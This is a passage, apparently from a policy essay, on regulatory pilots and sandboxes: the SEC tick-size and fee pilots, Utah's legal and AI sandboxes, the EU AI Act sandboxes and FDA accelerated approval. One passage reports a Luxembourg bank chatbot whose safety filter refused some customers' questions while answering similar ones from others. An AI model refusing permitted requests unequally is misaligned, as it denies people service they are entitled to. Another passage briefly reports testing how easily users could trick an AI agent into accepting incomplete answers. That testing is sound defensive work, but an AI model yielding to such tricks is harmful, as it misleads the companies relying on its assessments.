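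The pilot had also run in calm markets, although the rule was meant to protect shares that were falling fast. The financial crisis then reopened the argument, which *Review of the Policy Debate over Short Sale Regulation* (McCaffrey, 2010) traces. In February 2010 the SEC introduced a narrower limit that applies once a share has fallen 10 per cent in a day.

The Tick Size Pilot of 2016 to 2018 tested a tighter rule on ticks, the smallest steps by which a quoted price can move. American exchanges cut the tick from 6.25 cents to one cent in 2000 and 2001, and some people blamed the change for a fall in the number of small companies going public. They thought smaller ticks reduced the profits of dealers who trade these companies' shares and pay for research on them.

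The exchanges sorted 2,399 smaller companies into categories by size, share price and trading volume. They drew companies at random from each category, in proportion to its size, to fill three test groups of 400, and left the rest as a control group. Each test group had the previous group's restrictions plus one more, so comparing neighbouring groups isolates the effect of each restriction. The table gives the changes up to December 2017, as reported in Rosenblatt Securities' *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program* (2018), which the exchanges commissioned.

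| Group | Rule | Gap between buying and selling prices | Shares on offer at the best price | Daily trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One-cent steps | +0.7% | +25% | +20% |
| Test 1 | Quotes in five-cent steps | +14% | +335% | −3% |
| Test 2 | Most trades in five-cent steps too | +14% | +369% | +8% |
| Test 3 | Also limits on matching a quoted price without displaying one | +24% | +471% | +18% |

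Because of the gap between buying and selling prices, an investor who bought $10,000 of shares in the first test group and immediately sold them would have lost about $86 before the pilot and $99 during it. The gap rose most in the third test group, but the difference between that group and the second was not statistically significant. The large rise in shares on offer at the best price partly reflected the combining of orders at one price that had once been spread over five. Within five or ten cents of the best price, the first two test groups had about as many shares on offer as the control group.

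The volume column shows why officials needed a control group. Trading in the second test group rose by 8 per cent, and without a control group they might have credited the five-cent steps. But trading in the control group rose by 20 per cent, perhaps because investors turned to smaller companies after the election of November 2016, so the five-cent steps probably slowed the growth in trading.

Averages hid large differences between companies. In the first test group, the gap almost tripled for companies where it had been narrowest. Where it had been about ten cents or more, it shrank by 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for similar control companies. SEC staff later matched each test company with the ten most similar control companies on six measures, including price and volatility, to see which kinds of company gained.

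The pilot had two weaknesses that an AI permission could easily repeat. By the end of 2017, 47 companies had left the test groups because their share price had fallen below a dollar, but Rosenblatt Securities lists none that left the control group for that reason. The test groups therefore lost some of their weakest companies, which may have made the five-cent steps look slightly better than they were. The experiment also could not answer the question that had prompted it, because companies still deciding whether to go public were not in any of the groups. One-cent steps returned when the pilot ended in autumn 2018.

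### The experiment that a court stopped

The SEC's next experiment, a two-year Transaction Fee Pilot adopted in 2019, never began. American exchanges usually charge a fee to traders who accept a posted price and pass most of it on as a rebate to whoever posted the price. Critics suspect that brokers send customers' orders wherever the rebate is highest, even if another exchange would serve the customer better. The pilot would have kept the existing fee limit of 0.3 cents a share for some stocks, lowered it to 0.1 cents for others, and banned exchanges from paying rebates on the rest.

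Several exchanges that profit from the arrangement sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the pilot down in *New York Stock Exchange v. SEC* (2020). American agencies have only the powers Congress gives them. The SEC relied on its general power to make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the law on stock exchanges. The court held that this power did not cover a one-off rule that would impose heavy and unequal costs on firms merely to collect data.

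The court objected in particular that the SEC had no plan for new regulation. The SEC had taken no position on whether fees were harming anyone, could not predict how the pilot would affect the market, and did not know whether the data would be useful. The law also forbids the SEC to burden competition unnecessarily. The judges contrasted the pilot with a telegram service that the telecommunications regulator had allowed for a two-year trial. The court had upheld that trial in 1970 because it tested a workable solution to an identified problem. The judges also accepted the exchanges' point that Congress had ordered the Tick Size Pilot.

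In a separate opinion reproduced by FindLaw, Judge Pillard agreed with the result but thought the case was closer. She noted that Congress had ordered only a study of tick sizes. A bill for a pilot passed the House 412 to 4 but never became law, and the SEC ran the pilot on its own authority. In her view, the SEC may experiment under its general powers if it states what problem it suspects, how the trial would test for it, and what it might do in response to the results. She added that forming a testable hypothesis does not mean prejudging the answer.

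In 2024 the SEC cut the limit on fees to 0.1 cents for the whole market, the same level it had wanted to try on some shares. Exchanges sued again, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the cut in *Cboe Global Markets, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), noting that agencies have no general duty to produce empirical evidence. The SEC could therefore impose on the whole market a limit it had not been allowed to test on some shares, which is awkward for anyone who wants rules to rest on evidence.

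The two rulings are consistent, because by 2024 the SEC had named the problems it wanted to solve, had gathered new studies, and was cutting tick sizes, which required lower fees. Still, a limit that covers every share leaves none under the old limit for comparison. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm that had supported the exchanges' case against the 2019 pilot, now wants a pilot itself. Its *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026) proposes two years of half-cent ticks for 30 shares chosen at random from the 60 most heavily quoted that meet its criteria, with the other 30 as the control group.

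A designer who needs a new law for a staged permission should ask for explicit wording, especially because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. The law should explicitly let the agency treat similar applicants differently for a limited time to measure the effects of access, and choose between them by lot. It should name the suspected harm or benefit, the longest time the difference may last, and the decision the agency must make when the results arrive. It should also let the agency collect records from applicants who are still waiting. The 2020 case concerned costs imposed on firms that had not asked for them, so an agency that only decides who gets a new product first may have an easier time in court, but explicit authority is still safer than relying on a favorable ruling.

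### What European legislatures did with the power

Explicit permission to experiment does not guarantee a good experiment. In *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products*, Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong distinguish two kinds of experiment. Some lift a rule so that a firm can try out a product. Others test the rule itself, and in these legislators often divide a sector into two groups. A staged permission normally tests only a product, but adding a comparison group lets it test the rule as well.

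In 2011 the Dutch legal scholars Rob van Gestel and Gijs van Dijck argued that experiments could improve the quality of legislation. By 2018 more than 50 Dutch statutes allowed them. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) shows that such experiments have often been done poorly. It draws on a 2019 review by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government. The review found contradictory aims and badly chosen samples in two decades of French experiments. Some authorities extended a measure to everyone before anyone had evaluated it, and some used an experiment to support a decision they had already made.

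In 2012 the Netherlands let dentists set their own prices as an experiment, but it did so across the whole country at once. With no group still under the old pricing rules, nobody could have told how much of any price rise came from the change. The government ended the experiment early under political pressure and disregarded the regulator's preliminary evaluation.

Another Dutch experiment let universities pay doctoral candidates a scholarship instead of employing them, partly to see whether this would create more places. Only the University of Groningen, where Ranchordás was then a professor, took part. After years of the experiment, nobody knew whether the scholarships had changed the results. Some scholarship students also felt they were getting a worse deal than colleagues with employment contracts.

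Ranchordás warns that the word "experiment" can make a political compromise look scientific. Opponents may accept a temporary measure that they would have voted against as a permanent one, and then neither side has much reason to want a clear result. The people who promoted a staged permission should therefore not evaluate it. Bauknecht, Bischoff and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Pathways*, summarise a similar proposal by the economist Michael Greenstone, who wanted governments to introduce rules in a way that makes their effects measurable and to pay for independent evaluation.

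### Is it fair to admit people by lot?

The Groningen students' complaint applies to every design in this section. Two councils with equally good applications get different treatment, and the one that waits may suffer an intrusion that the model would have prevented. Judges have taken this objection seriously. European courts and legal scholars long doubted that experimental laws were constitutional, and the D.C. Circuit counted the fee pilot's "disparate" burdens against it.

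In Europe, the usual legal defence of unequal treatment in an experiment is that the experiment cannot work without it. In 1993 the French Constitutional Council accepted unequal treatment on condition that the law defined the experiment's nature and scope, and how it would be evaluated before the legislature kept, changed or dropped the measure. Ranchordás concludes that the difference in treatment must be necessary for the experiment and proportionate to the expected knowledge. She therefore argues that bad methods are a legal defect as well as a scientific one, because an experiment that can't produce knowledge can't justify unequal treatment.

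That argument is persuasive, and it counts against some popular arrangements. A government that admits twenty organisations of its own choosing also treats applicants unequally, and it learns less from doing so. When a developer can support only 300 councils at a time, some have to wait. A lottery gives every eligible council the same chance, whereas selection by officials favours those with good connections. Admitting applicants in random order is easier to defend than refusing some at random, because everyone is eventually admitted unless the results are bad.

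The reply is weaker when officials already know the answer. If good evidence shows that a model prevents intrusions, it is hard to justify making councils wait for a cleaner comparison. The designer should say beforehand what result would end the waiting. Consent is also a difficulty, because a council can agree to take part when the residents whose records it holds have not. Ranchordás prefers voluntary participation as far as possible, and officials can still use a lottery among volunteers. The result then applies to volunteers, and officials should be cautious about extending it to people who would never have applied.

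### Drawing lots for trusted access

With 1,200 councils in the queue, officials could start by asking whether the security model reduces serious intrusions. If 4 per cent of councils suffer one in a year and the model has no effect, officials could expect about 3 among the first 300 councils in three months and 9 among the other 900. That is far too few intrusions to tell whether the model worked. Showing that it halved the yearly rate would take about 1,140 councils in each group.

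Officials could answer the question by measuring a more common outcome, such as slow repairs. Suppose 40 per cent of councils normally leave a known critical flaw unrepaired for more than a month, and officials hope access will cut this to 30 per cent. Comparing the first 300 councils with the 900 still waiting would give them about a 90 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. Faster repairs should mean fewer intrusions, though the trial would not prove it. Every council should have to send the same records from the day it applies, because a council without the model has little reason to report its failures voluntarily.

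Effects can spread from the admitted group to the comparison group. When villagers in Kenya took a deworming drug, their untreated neighbours also caught fewer worms. If an admitted council finds a flaw in payroll software that others also use, the supplier may repair it for everybody, and the comparison would then understate the benefit.

Criminals can cause the opposite error by switching targets. Suppose they would have made 100 successful attacks in a year without the model, 50 on the 600 councils that have it and 50 on the 600 that don't. The model stops 20 of the attacks on the councils that have it, and the criminals successfully attack the other councils instead. The counts are now 30 and 70, so the model appears to have cut attacks by more than half, although the total is still 100.

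Officials can check for this by varying the share of councils they admit in each county, perhaps one in five in some counties and four in five in others. If criminals are moving on to councils without the model, those councils will suffer more attacks in counties where most of their neighbours have it. Where councils share a software supplier, officials can draw lots by supplier, so that they admit or leave out all of a supplier's customers together. That reduces the spread of benefits between the groups, but it leaves fewer independent units, so the comparison needs more councils.

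Many of the harms that worry regulators fall on people who never use the model. Suppose a permission lets debt collectors use a model to phone people about debts. The collectors' records may show higher repayments and no complaints, while some of the people called skip meals to pay debts they don't owe. Officials should randomly choose which towns, rather than which firms, get the model, and have an independent team interview people with debts in both groups of towns. In general, the unit of comparison should be large enough to include the people who would be harmed.

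Some harms cross geographic boundaries. A fraudster with an account in Leeds can rob a pensioner in Lyon, so comparing towns or countries would not attribute the loss correctly. The regulator then has to trace individual cases, for example by requiring the developer to search its logs when the police recover a fraudulent message. Tracing finds only the cases that victims report, so it gives a minimum count.

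The comparison group will also rarely be without AI. Councils waiting for one security model can often buy another, and the difference between the groups then measures only what this model adds to the tools already on sale. Officials deciding whether to widen access usually need that figure. But it shrinks as rival products improve, even if the model is as useful or as dangerous as before, so the evaluators should record which tools the waiting councils use each month of the trial.

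## Running a sandbox so that the regulator learns

A government that wants to supervise a small first stage of deployment may already have a regulatory sandbox it can use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or other technology, 31 of them national schemes for AI. Ahern's *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) traces the idea to Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, who took it from clinical trials. A clinical trial is designed to answer a stated question about a drug, and the regulator acts on the answer. Sandboxes also test products under supervision, but it is much harder to find out what officials wanted to learn or what they did with the results.

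### From application to exit

Suppose a start-up has built a model that tells tenants how to respond to an eviction notice, in a place where only lawyers may give such advice, and it applies to a sandbox. Officials deciding whether to admit it might set conditions like those of Utah's AI sandbox. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) requires a firm to show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that consumers may gain substantially, that it has a plan to monitor and reduce the risks, and that the size and length of the test suit those risks. These conditions protect the public, but a firm could meet them all with a trial from which officials would learn nothing new, such as the fourth test of a tenants' model in the same city.

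The firm and the regulator then agree on a test plan. In December 2025 the European Commission consulted on a draft implementing act (detailed rules for putting a law into practice) for the sandboxes in the EU's AI Act. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that the draft requires each plan to cover objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards. The tenants' firm could give its objective as "prepare the product for launch" or "find out how often tenants miss a court deadline after following the model's advice". Either would complete that part of the form, but only the second would help somebody decide whether to change the lawyers-only rule.

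Safeguards affect what the trial measures. If a lawyer corrects every answer before the tenant sees it, the trial measures how well the lawyer and the model work together. This may be the right way to protect tenants, but to learn about the model as well, the regulator has to make the firm keep the model's first draft of each answer along with the lawyer's corrections.

During the trial, an official usually advises the firm and checks its conduct. Utah's office must audit participants regularly, and it can end an agreement at any time for any reason.

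The trial ends with an exit report. In Utah's general sandbox, which is separate from its AI sandbox, a company has 30 days after leaving to report any harm to consumers, lawsuits and complaints, according to the state law reproduced by FindLaw. For the tenants' model, this report could easily be blank, since a family that lost its home may never find out that the model gave them the wrong date. The report would be more useful if it also included how many people the model advised, how often a lawyer corrected it, and which legal questions nobody could settle.

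When a sandbox test ends, officials can license the firm, change the rule for everyone, publish guidance on how the existing rule applies, or file the report and take no further action. Licensing helps the firm, but it does not by itself mean the regulator has learned anything.

### What economists measured in Britain

The best studies of sandboxes examine the one that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016 for financial technology firms. The FCA admitted firms in batches, so at any moment some had entered and others had not. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses this staggered entry to estimate how joining affected firms. Firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after they entered, and their chance of raising any rose by 50 per cent. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

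The working paper *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) covers money raised between 2014 and 2019 by sandbox firms and a large group of comparable firms outside. Small and young firms gained the most, and more of the new money came from first-time and foreign investors, who know least about British start-ups. Firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law. This suggests that entry helped because the FCA's officials were guiding firms through rules the firms didn't understand, and investors found this reassuring.

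Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, were less sure that entry helped the participants. Of the 111 firms that entered between 2016 and 2019, they matched those with enough data to firms founded in the same industry and year, which gave them 38 pairs to compare fundraising and 46 to compare size.

| | Matched firms outside | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
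|---|---|---|---|
| Share of quarters in which a firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Average number of employees | 11 | 19 | 25 |

Sandbox firms raised money more often than the matched firms, but they were already doing so before they joined. Neither change after entry was statistically significant. Hellmann and his co-authors conclude that the scheme mostly attracted or selected better firms. The estimate is rough because there are only 38 pairs. Their data are consistent with a gain of five percentage points in the chance of raising money each quarter, but not with a 50% increase (about ten points). They think different statistical methods may explain part of the disagreement with the other study.

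The study also looked at firms that never entered the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a firm joined, more new companies started in its industry, and a year after it joined, more companies there raised money. Competitors may have learned what the rules allow from the FCA's decisions about that firm. For example, the FCA agreed with an early crowdfunding platform that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the same treatment. But the study did not test this explanation, and the FCA may have admitted firms from industries that were already about to grow.

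Both studies measure what happened to companies, not whether the FCA became better at spotting dangerous products or whether customers were better off. This is the main complaint in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025), a review of the model's first decade by an American law professor who has long been sceptical of it. Cornelli and his co-authors would probably agree with much of her criticism. They warn, in a passage Allen quotes, that their results do not show that sandboxes benefit society as a whole, and they accept that investors may have treated admission as a stamp of approval.

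### Who applies, and who never does

Every sandbox in these studies admits volunteers, which limits what its officials can find out. Allen points out that they learn nothing about firms whose products already comply with the law, since those firms don't need a sandbox. They also learn nothing about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. In the tenants' case, the start-up may have 300 users in the sandbox while far more tenants put the same questions to a general chatbot, whose developer never applies because it says the chatbot does not give legal advice. The regulator could end up with detailed records about the start-up when the chatbot is the larger risk.

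Officials then choose among the volunteers, often with few published criteria. Strict criteria can leave few firms to test. An international network of financial regulators tried to run tests in several countries at once and required each firm to qualify in every country where it wanted to operate. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not tried a second round.

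Choosing applicants by lottery would still leave out firms that never apply, so the regulator also needs some information about those firms. It could ask the developer of the general chatbot how many eviction questions its model receives each month, and send it a sample of the test questions that the start-up has to answer.

The relationship between officials and the firms they admit can also distort the evidence. A regulator that chose a firm, advised it for a year and announced its admission in a press release will want the firm to succeed. Allen worries that such officials absorb the industry's worldview and may be slow to share bad news with other regulators.

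### Looking for rules that changed

The FCA published a review of its own sandbox in 2017. By Allen's account, the FCA claimed that the scheme had shortened the time and perhaps reduced the cost of reaching the market, improved firms' access to finance, allowed more products to be tested, and let the FCA build suitable consumer protections into new products. None of these is a change to a general rule. In a 2019 review, which Hellmann and colleagues quote, the FCA said that it had produced policy on innovation in financial markets, without naming a trial that led to any of it. Trials may well have influenced officials who later wrote rules, but nobody has traced a particular British rule to a particular trial, whereas the SEC's abolition of the uptick rule can be traced to the SEC's pilot.

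Canada offers more direct evidence about whether regulators learn from sandboxes, and most of it is discouraging. The legal scholar Douglas Sarro studied how Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. According to Allen, Sarro found that regulators mostly acted on risks that resembled ones they knew from traditional markets, or that had already harmed customers badly enough to attract public attention. They also kept supervising firms under special terms long after the firms had supposedly left the sandbox, which made the trial a substitute for the general rule it was meant to inform.

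Sandboxes also take a lot of resources to run. A 2019 report for the United Nations found that almost two thirds of the regulators its researchers interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources their sandbox would need. It concluded that officials could settle most of the regulatory questions raised in sandbox tests without a live test, for example through an office that advises firms. This is good evidence against waiving a rule just to find out what it means, but weaker evidence about questions that depend on how customers behave, which advice alone cannot answer.

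### What Utah learned from 76,216 legal services

Utah has published more about harm than most sandbox operators. In August 2020 its Supreme Court, which regulates lawyers in the state, opened a sandbox where non-lawyers could provide legal services and own businesses that sold them. The court later extended the pilot from two years to seven, so it ends in 2027. Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel (2025) report the results in *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox*, written for IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that helped develop the model.

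By January 2024 the participants had provided 76,216 services. The sandbox office had received 14 complaints, nine of them about harms that the scheme had defined in advance, such as a wrong legal result or the purchase of an unnecessary service. That is about one complaint for every 5,400 services, and one harm complaint for every 8,500. The evaluation reports complaints for below 0.01 per cent of services, but its own counts give about 0.02 per cent. Three audits found no material harm.

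Defining the harms before the trial and publishing the counts nearly every month was good practice. The low number of complaints is still hard to interpret, because clients can only complain about mistakes they notice. If only one harmed client in 50 complained, about 450 services would have been harmful, or one in 170. End-of-life planning, such as writing wills, was the largest category in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a faulty will may go unnoticed until the client dies. Nobody collects equivalent figures for ordinary lawyers in Utah, so the evaluators could not say whether the sandbox was safer or more dangerous than the normal system.

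Officials also learned much less about the trial's most interesting question, how well people who are not lawyers can deliver legal services. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* reports that the share of services involving lawyers rose from 72 to 79 per cent. The office sorted participants into three levels by the novelty of their methods and admitted only one at the highest level. That participant never opened for business and later withdrew. Most of the reassuring evidence is therefore about lawyers working in new kinds of company.

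Utah's court did change some rules in response to experience, but only those of the sandbox itself. In March 2023 it limited admission to firms whose services would help people who currently cannot get legal help. People who had run the scheme told the evaluators that the original design had spent too much effort on low-risk firms, a useful lesson about supervision. They also said that firms needed a way to move from the sandbox to a permanent licence. The court will decide what happens to these reforms when the pilot ends in 2027. Other states have meanwhile proposed or started similar schemes, perhaps before much evidence about Utah's was available.

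### Utah's waivers for AI

In 2024 Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular laws for particular firms. One such firm, Doctronic, has a model that handles requests to renew prescriptions. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026), Doctronic's agreement suspended professional licensing rules for a year and let the model decide on renewals of 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still had to see a doctor for a new prescription, and privacy and cybersecurity laws still applied. Federal law technically forbids such a service too, but the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported.

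In July 2026 Utah's medical board wanted the trial stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state instead expanded the programme, with new trials in October covering acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large hospital groups, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Bringing in outside evaluators is an improvement, because the office that granted the waivers has a stake in their success.

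The evaluators could settle much of the argument with the board by having doctors decide a random sample of the same renewal requests without seeing the model's answers. When a doctor and the model disagreed, another doctor would review the case without knowing which answer came from the model. This would show how often each was wrong. Counting patients who came to harm would show much less, because renewals of low-risk drugs rarely hurt anyone quickly.

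While the programme was growing, Utah's legislature removed two requirements that tied it to learning. The 2024 law had required the office to work with participants to set benchmarks and assess outcomes, and to consider how useful a firm's product was to the office's learning agenda, the list of policy questions it had chosen to study. The amendments removing these requirements took effect on 6 May 2026. They also allow two one-year extensions instead of one, so a waiver can last three years. The office must still audit participants and report its findings to a legislative committee every November, along with any laws it recommends. It could still set benchmarks in its agreements, but a firm that objected could now reply that no law requires them.

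The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has influenced legislation. Its *Policy Work* describes a 2025 law on mental health chatbots, which strengthened protection of users' data and gave responsible developers a safe harbour, and a 2026 law on deepfakes and on labelling where digital media came from. The office credits its own studies for both laws and, for the first, also its talks with people affected. Its account mentions no data from a waiver trial. That fits the United Nations finding that regulators can learn a good deal by asking, and it means that what the waivers add has yet to be shown.

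The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes Utah's approach, argues that waivers for single companies should give way to performance benchmarks that any company could try to meet, and that these could later guide legislators. For example, a renewal service might have to match doctors' error rate on a standard set of requests. The trials would have to produce the figures for such a benchmark, so the deleted duty is a serious loss.

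### What Europe's AI Act asks of its sandboxes

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox and lists "contributing to evidence-based regulatory learning" among the sandboxes' aims. A firm can develop and test a new system there for a limited time before selling it. National authorities will not fine a participant that follows their guidance in good faith for breaking the Act, but the participant remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

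In May 2026, three months before the original deadline, only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026, *MARLA*). It also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applicants, to 2 December 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the new deadline will therefore have only four months to learn from it before those duties apply. Early results will have to come from countries that open sooner, but later results can still inform how authorities interpret the duties.

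Ahern names three difficulties: capacity, coordination and whether firms will take part. About 70 per cent of member states already have a sandbox for financial technology, but AI sandboxes must cover health, employment and fundamental rights, which few authorities can judge alone. If 27 authorities each interpret the same article, a firm may look for the most lenient authority. An authority that attracted many firms through leniency would collect many reports, but mostly from firms that wanted easy approval.

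Firms may also see little reason to apply. A European sandbox cannot relax the Act's rules, and completing a trial does not earn a firm the legal presumption that its system complies. A firm can get that presumption by following official technical standards, without showing a regulator its unfinished product. The sandbox is likely to appeal mainly to small firms that can't afford specialist lawyers, and the Act gives them priority. Officials will learn where small firms get stuck, and should be careful about applying those lessons to large companies.

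The Act requires two kinds of report from which the EU could learn. An exit report describes a firm's tests and their results, and the firm can use it later to help show that it complies. Each authority also reports every year on best practice, incidents and lessons, so that the EU can revise the rules. But according to Buscemi and colleagues, the Commission, its AI Office and the board of national representatives can see an exit report only if both the firm and the authority agree. If seven out of ten firms do well and agree to share their reports, but the three whose tests went badly refuse, the Commission will see only the seven encouraging reports. The annual report could correct this, but only if the authority includes the failures.

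### From one firm's trial to a rule

Even a frank report from one firm is rarely enough to change a law. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi et al., 2026) divides the participants into three levels. Firms test products at the bottom. In the middle, national authorities, standards bodies and the AI Office have the job of combining many small findings into one that the Commission can act on. The Commission is at the top and can adapt the rules. The paper distinguishes the law from the standards that interpret it and the tests that check a system against them. A finding can change any of these, and changing a test is much quicker than amending the law.

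Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also defend a moderate amount of legal uncertainty. If the Act says that a system must be "robust" and nobody has set a threshold, firms and officials have to work out what the word means in each case, and their answers can later become a standard. Setting a number too early would stop that process. This is persuasive if somebody collects the answers. Otherwise each new firm has to work through the same uncertainty from the start.

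Two cases that Buscemi and colleagues describe show how findings can fail to reach others who could use them. The first took place outside a sandbox, at a bank in Luxembourg. Researchers and the bank's customer service team wrote more than a hundred test questions for its chatbot in three languages, covering eleven sensitive categories of customer. The chatbot made no openly discriminatory remarks, but its safety filter refused some questions from members of one community while answering similar questions from others. The bank decided to correct this itself. It did not have to tell a regulator, because formal reporting covers serious incidents, so any other bank with a similar filter would have to discover the fault on its own.

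The second case was a sandbox pilot with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess risks to personal data. The tests compared an American language model with a European one, in English, Italian and French, and measured how easily a user could trick the agent into accepting incomplete answers. Performance differed enough between languages that testing in only one would have given misleading results. The agent was vulnerable to such tricks at first, and the firm added safeguards.

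Officials also learned about running sandboxes from the pilot. Covenance had to pay to run the models, which limited how much it could test. The organisers would refer this problem to the AI Office, which could consider sharing the costs. No data protection specialists took part, so the testers had to assume what the right answers were. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their two pilots illustrate a way of organising lessons but don't show that it improves results. The pilot also exposed a lack of guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission filled that gap in June 2026 by publishing a code of practice, but the code was already on its way, so it can't be credited to the pilot.

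### How far sandboxes reach frontier models

National sandboxes in Europe will mostly deal with products built on frontier models rather than the models themselves. EUSAiR, the EU project that ran the Covenance pilot and is developing methods for national authorities, excludes general-purpose models because the AI Office supervises them directly. A sandbox could admit a tenants' adviser that runs on a frontier model, but not the underlying model.

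Trials of products can still reveal faults in the underlying model. Suppose 20 firms in ten countries test products that run on the same model, and seven of them report that it invents legal deadlines. An authority supervising only two of those firms would see a coincidence, but the AI Office could see a fault in the model and ask its developer to fix it. For this to work, every exit report would have to name the model and its version, and the AI Office would have to receive the reports, which at present depends on consent.

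The amendments that European lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 would let the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox. That seems a better place than a national scheme for products that rely on the same few models. Buscemi and colleagues point out that general-purpose models are supervised without a national authority between the developer and the AI Office to collect and compare experience. They suggest that the Act's panel of independent scientists might fill the gap, but nobody has tried this.

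A sandbox for the models themselves would also give leading AI developers little reason to join. British start-ups applied because they wanted advice and credibility with investors, and a leading developer needs neither. It would probably join only in return for something it wants, such as permission to release a model sooner. The sandbox would then be one stage of a permission process in which the regulator could veto the release.

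### What separates a sandbox that teaches

Firms could benefit from Britain's sandbox without the regulator changing anything, so a designer can't assume that a popular scheme is also informative. The differences would look like this for the tenants' model.

| Part of the sandbox | Enough to help the firm | Also needed to teach the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | The firm qualifies and wants to enter | The trial would answer an open question about the lawyers-only rule |
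| Test plan | Steps towards a launch | A count of missed deadlines, and the result that would change the rule |
| Safeguards | A lawyer corrects bad advice | The firm keeps the model's uncorrected answers |
| Supervision | An official gives advice | Somebody who did not admit the firm evaluates the trial |
| Exit report | Proof of good conduct to show investors | The same format for every firm, with failures included |
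| Afterwards | A licence for the firm | A published decision about the rule by a set date |

The exit report will cause the most argument, because firms will stay away if competitors can read about their unfinished products. The agreement should therefore specify, before the trial starts, which parts stay secret. The start-up's code, prices and customer list can remain confidential, while the number of wrong deadlines, the safeguards the start-up tried and the unresolved legal questions go to whoever writes the rules. A firm should not be able to withdraw its permission to share this information after seeing its results.

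The last row takes almost no effort and is easy to leave out. Within, say, 90 days of receiving the exit report, officials should publish their decision to change the rule, keep it or run another trial, and explain why. If they decide that one firm with 300 users provided too little evidence, they should say how many users the next trial needs. Without a published decision, the firm's temporary terms may continue, as they did for the Canadian trading platforms.

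The designer can also apply the first row before opening a sandbox. If officials cannot name a rule or piece of guidance that the trial might change, they should advise the firm without suspending any law. The firm would still get much of the help that British start-ups seem to have valued, and the tenants would keep their legal protection.

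## Getting the promised evidence after access is granted

A regulator can ask a good question, arrange a proper comparison and set a date for its decision, and still never receive the results. A developer waiting for access has a reason to finish each test, because it brings permission closer, but once the developer has access, finishing a study may only put that permission at risk. Medicine has the longest record of this problem, because American officials have let companies sell some drugs on incomplete evidence since 1992 in return for a promise to complete it.

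### Cancer drugs sold on a promise

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through accelerated approval, a route for illnesses that existing treatments handle badly. A company must show an improvement in a stand-in measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, then run further trials to confirm that benefit, as Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) explain in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. For cancer drugs, a common stand-in is whether tumours shrink, which doctors can see within months, while they may need years to learn whether patients live longer. MDedge reported Cliff's warning that such measures work well in some cancers but not in others.

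Liu and colleagues checked 46 approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017, so every company had at least five years to finish its trials. The table combines figures from the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) and Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024).

| What had become of the 46 approvals | Share |
|---|---|
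| The FDA had converted them to regular approval | 63% |
| They had left the market | 22% |
| Trials were still running, after a median of 6.3 years | 15% |

Only 20 of the 46 approvals (43 per cent) were for drugs shown to help patients live longer or better. The FDA converted 29 to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without that proof. Some of their confirmatory trials probably used another stand-in, such as how long a tumour stays stable. A company can therefore finish its study on time without showing whether its drug improves survival or quality of life. According to The ASCO Post (2024), the researchers want every confirmatory trial to be large enough to detect gains in both.

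The 43 per cent could rise or fall. Oncology Nursing News notes that seven of the trials had not finished, that larger or longer trials might find benefits these missed, and that relying on published results may have overstated the benefit. The time to withdraw failed drugs fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period, but the time to regular approval rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Liu told RAPS (2024), a news service for regulatory professionals, that even after the trials end there is often real doubt about whether a drug works, and for which patients.

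The record is worse for drugs of all kinds than for cancer drugs alone. In 2017, Steven Woloshin and colleagues looked at 614 studies that the FDA had asked for when it approved drugs in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years after approval, companies had finished little more than half of the studies and had not started about a fifth.

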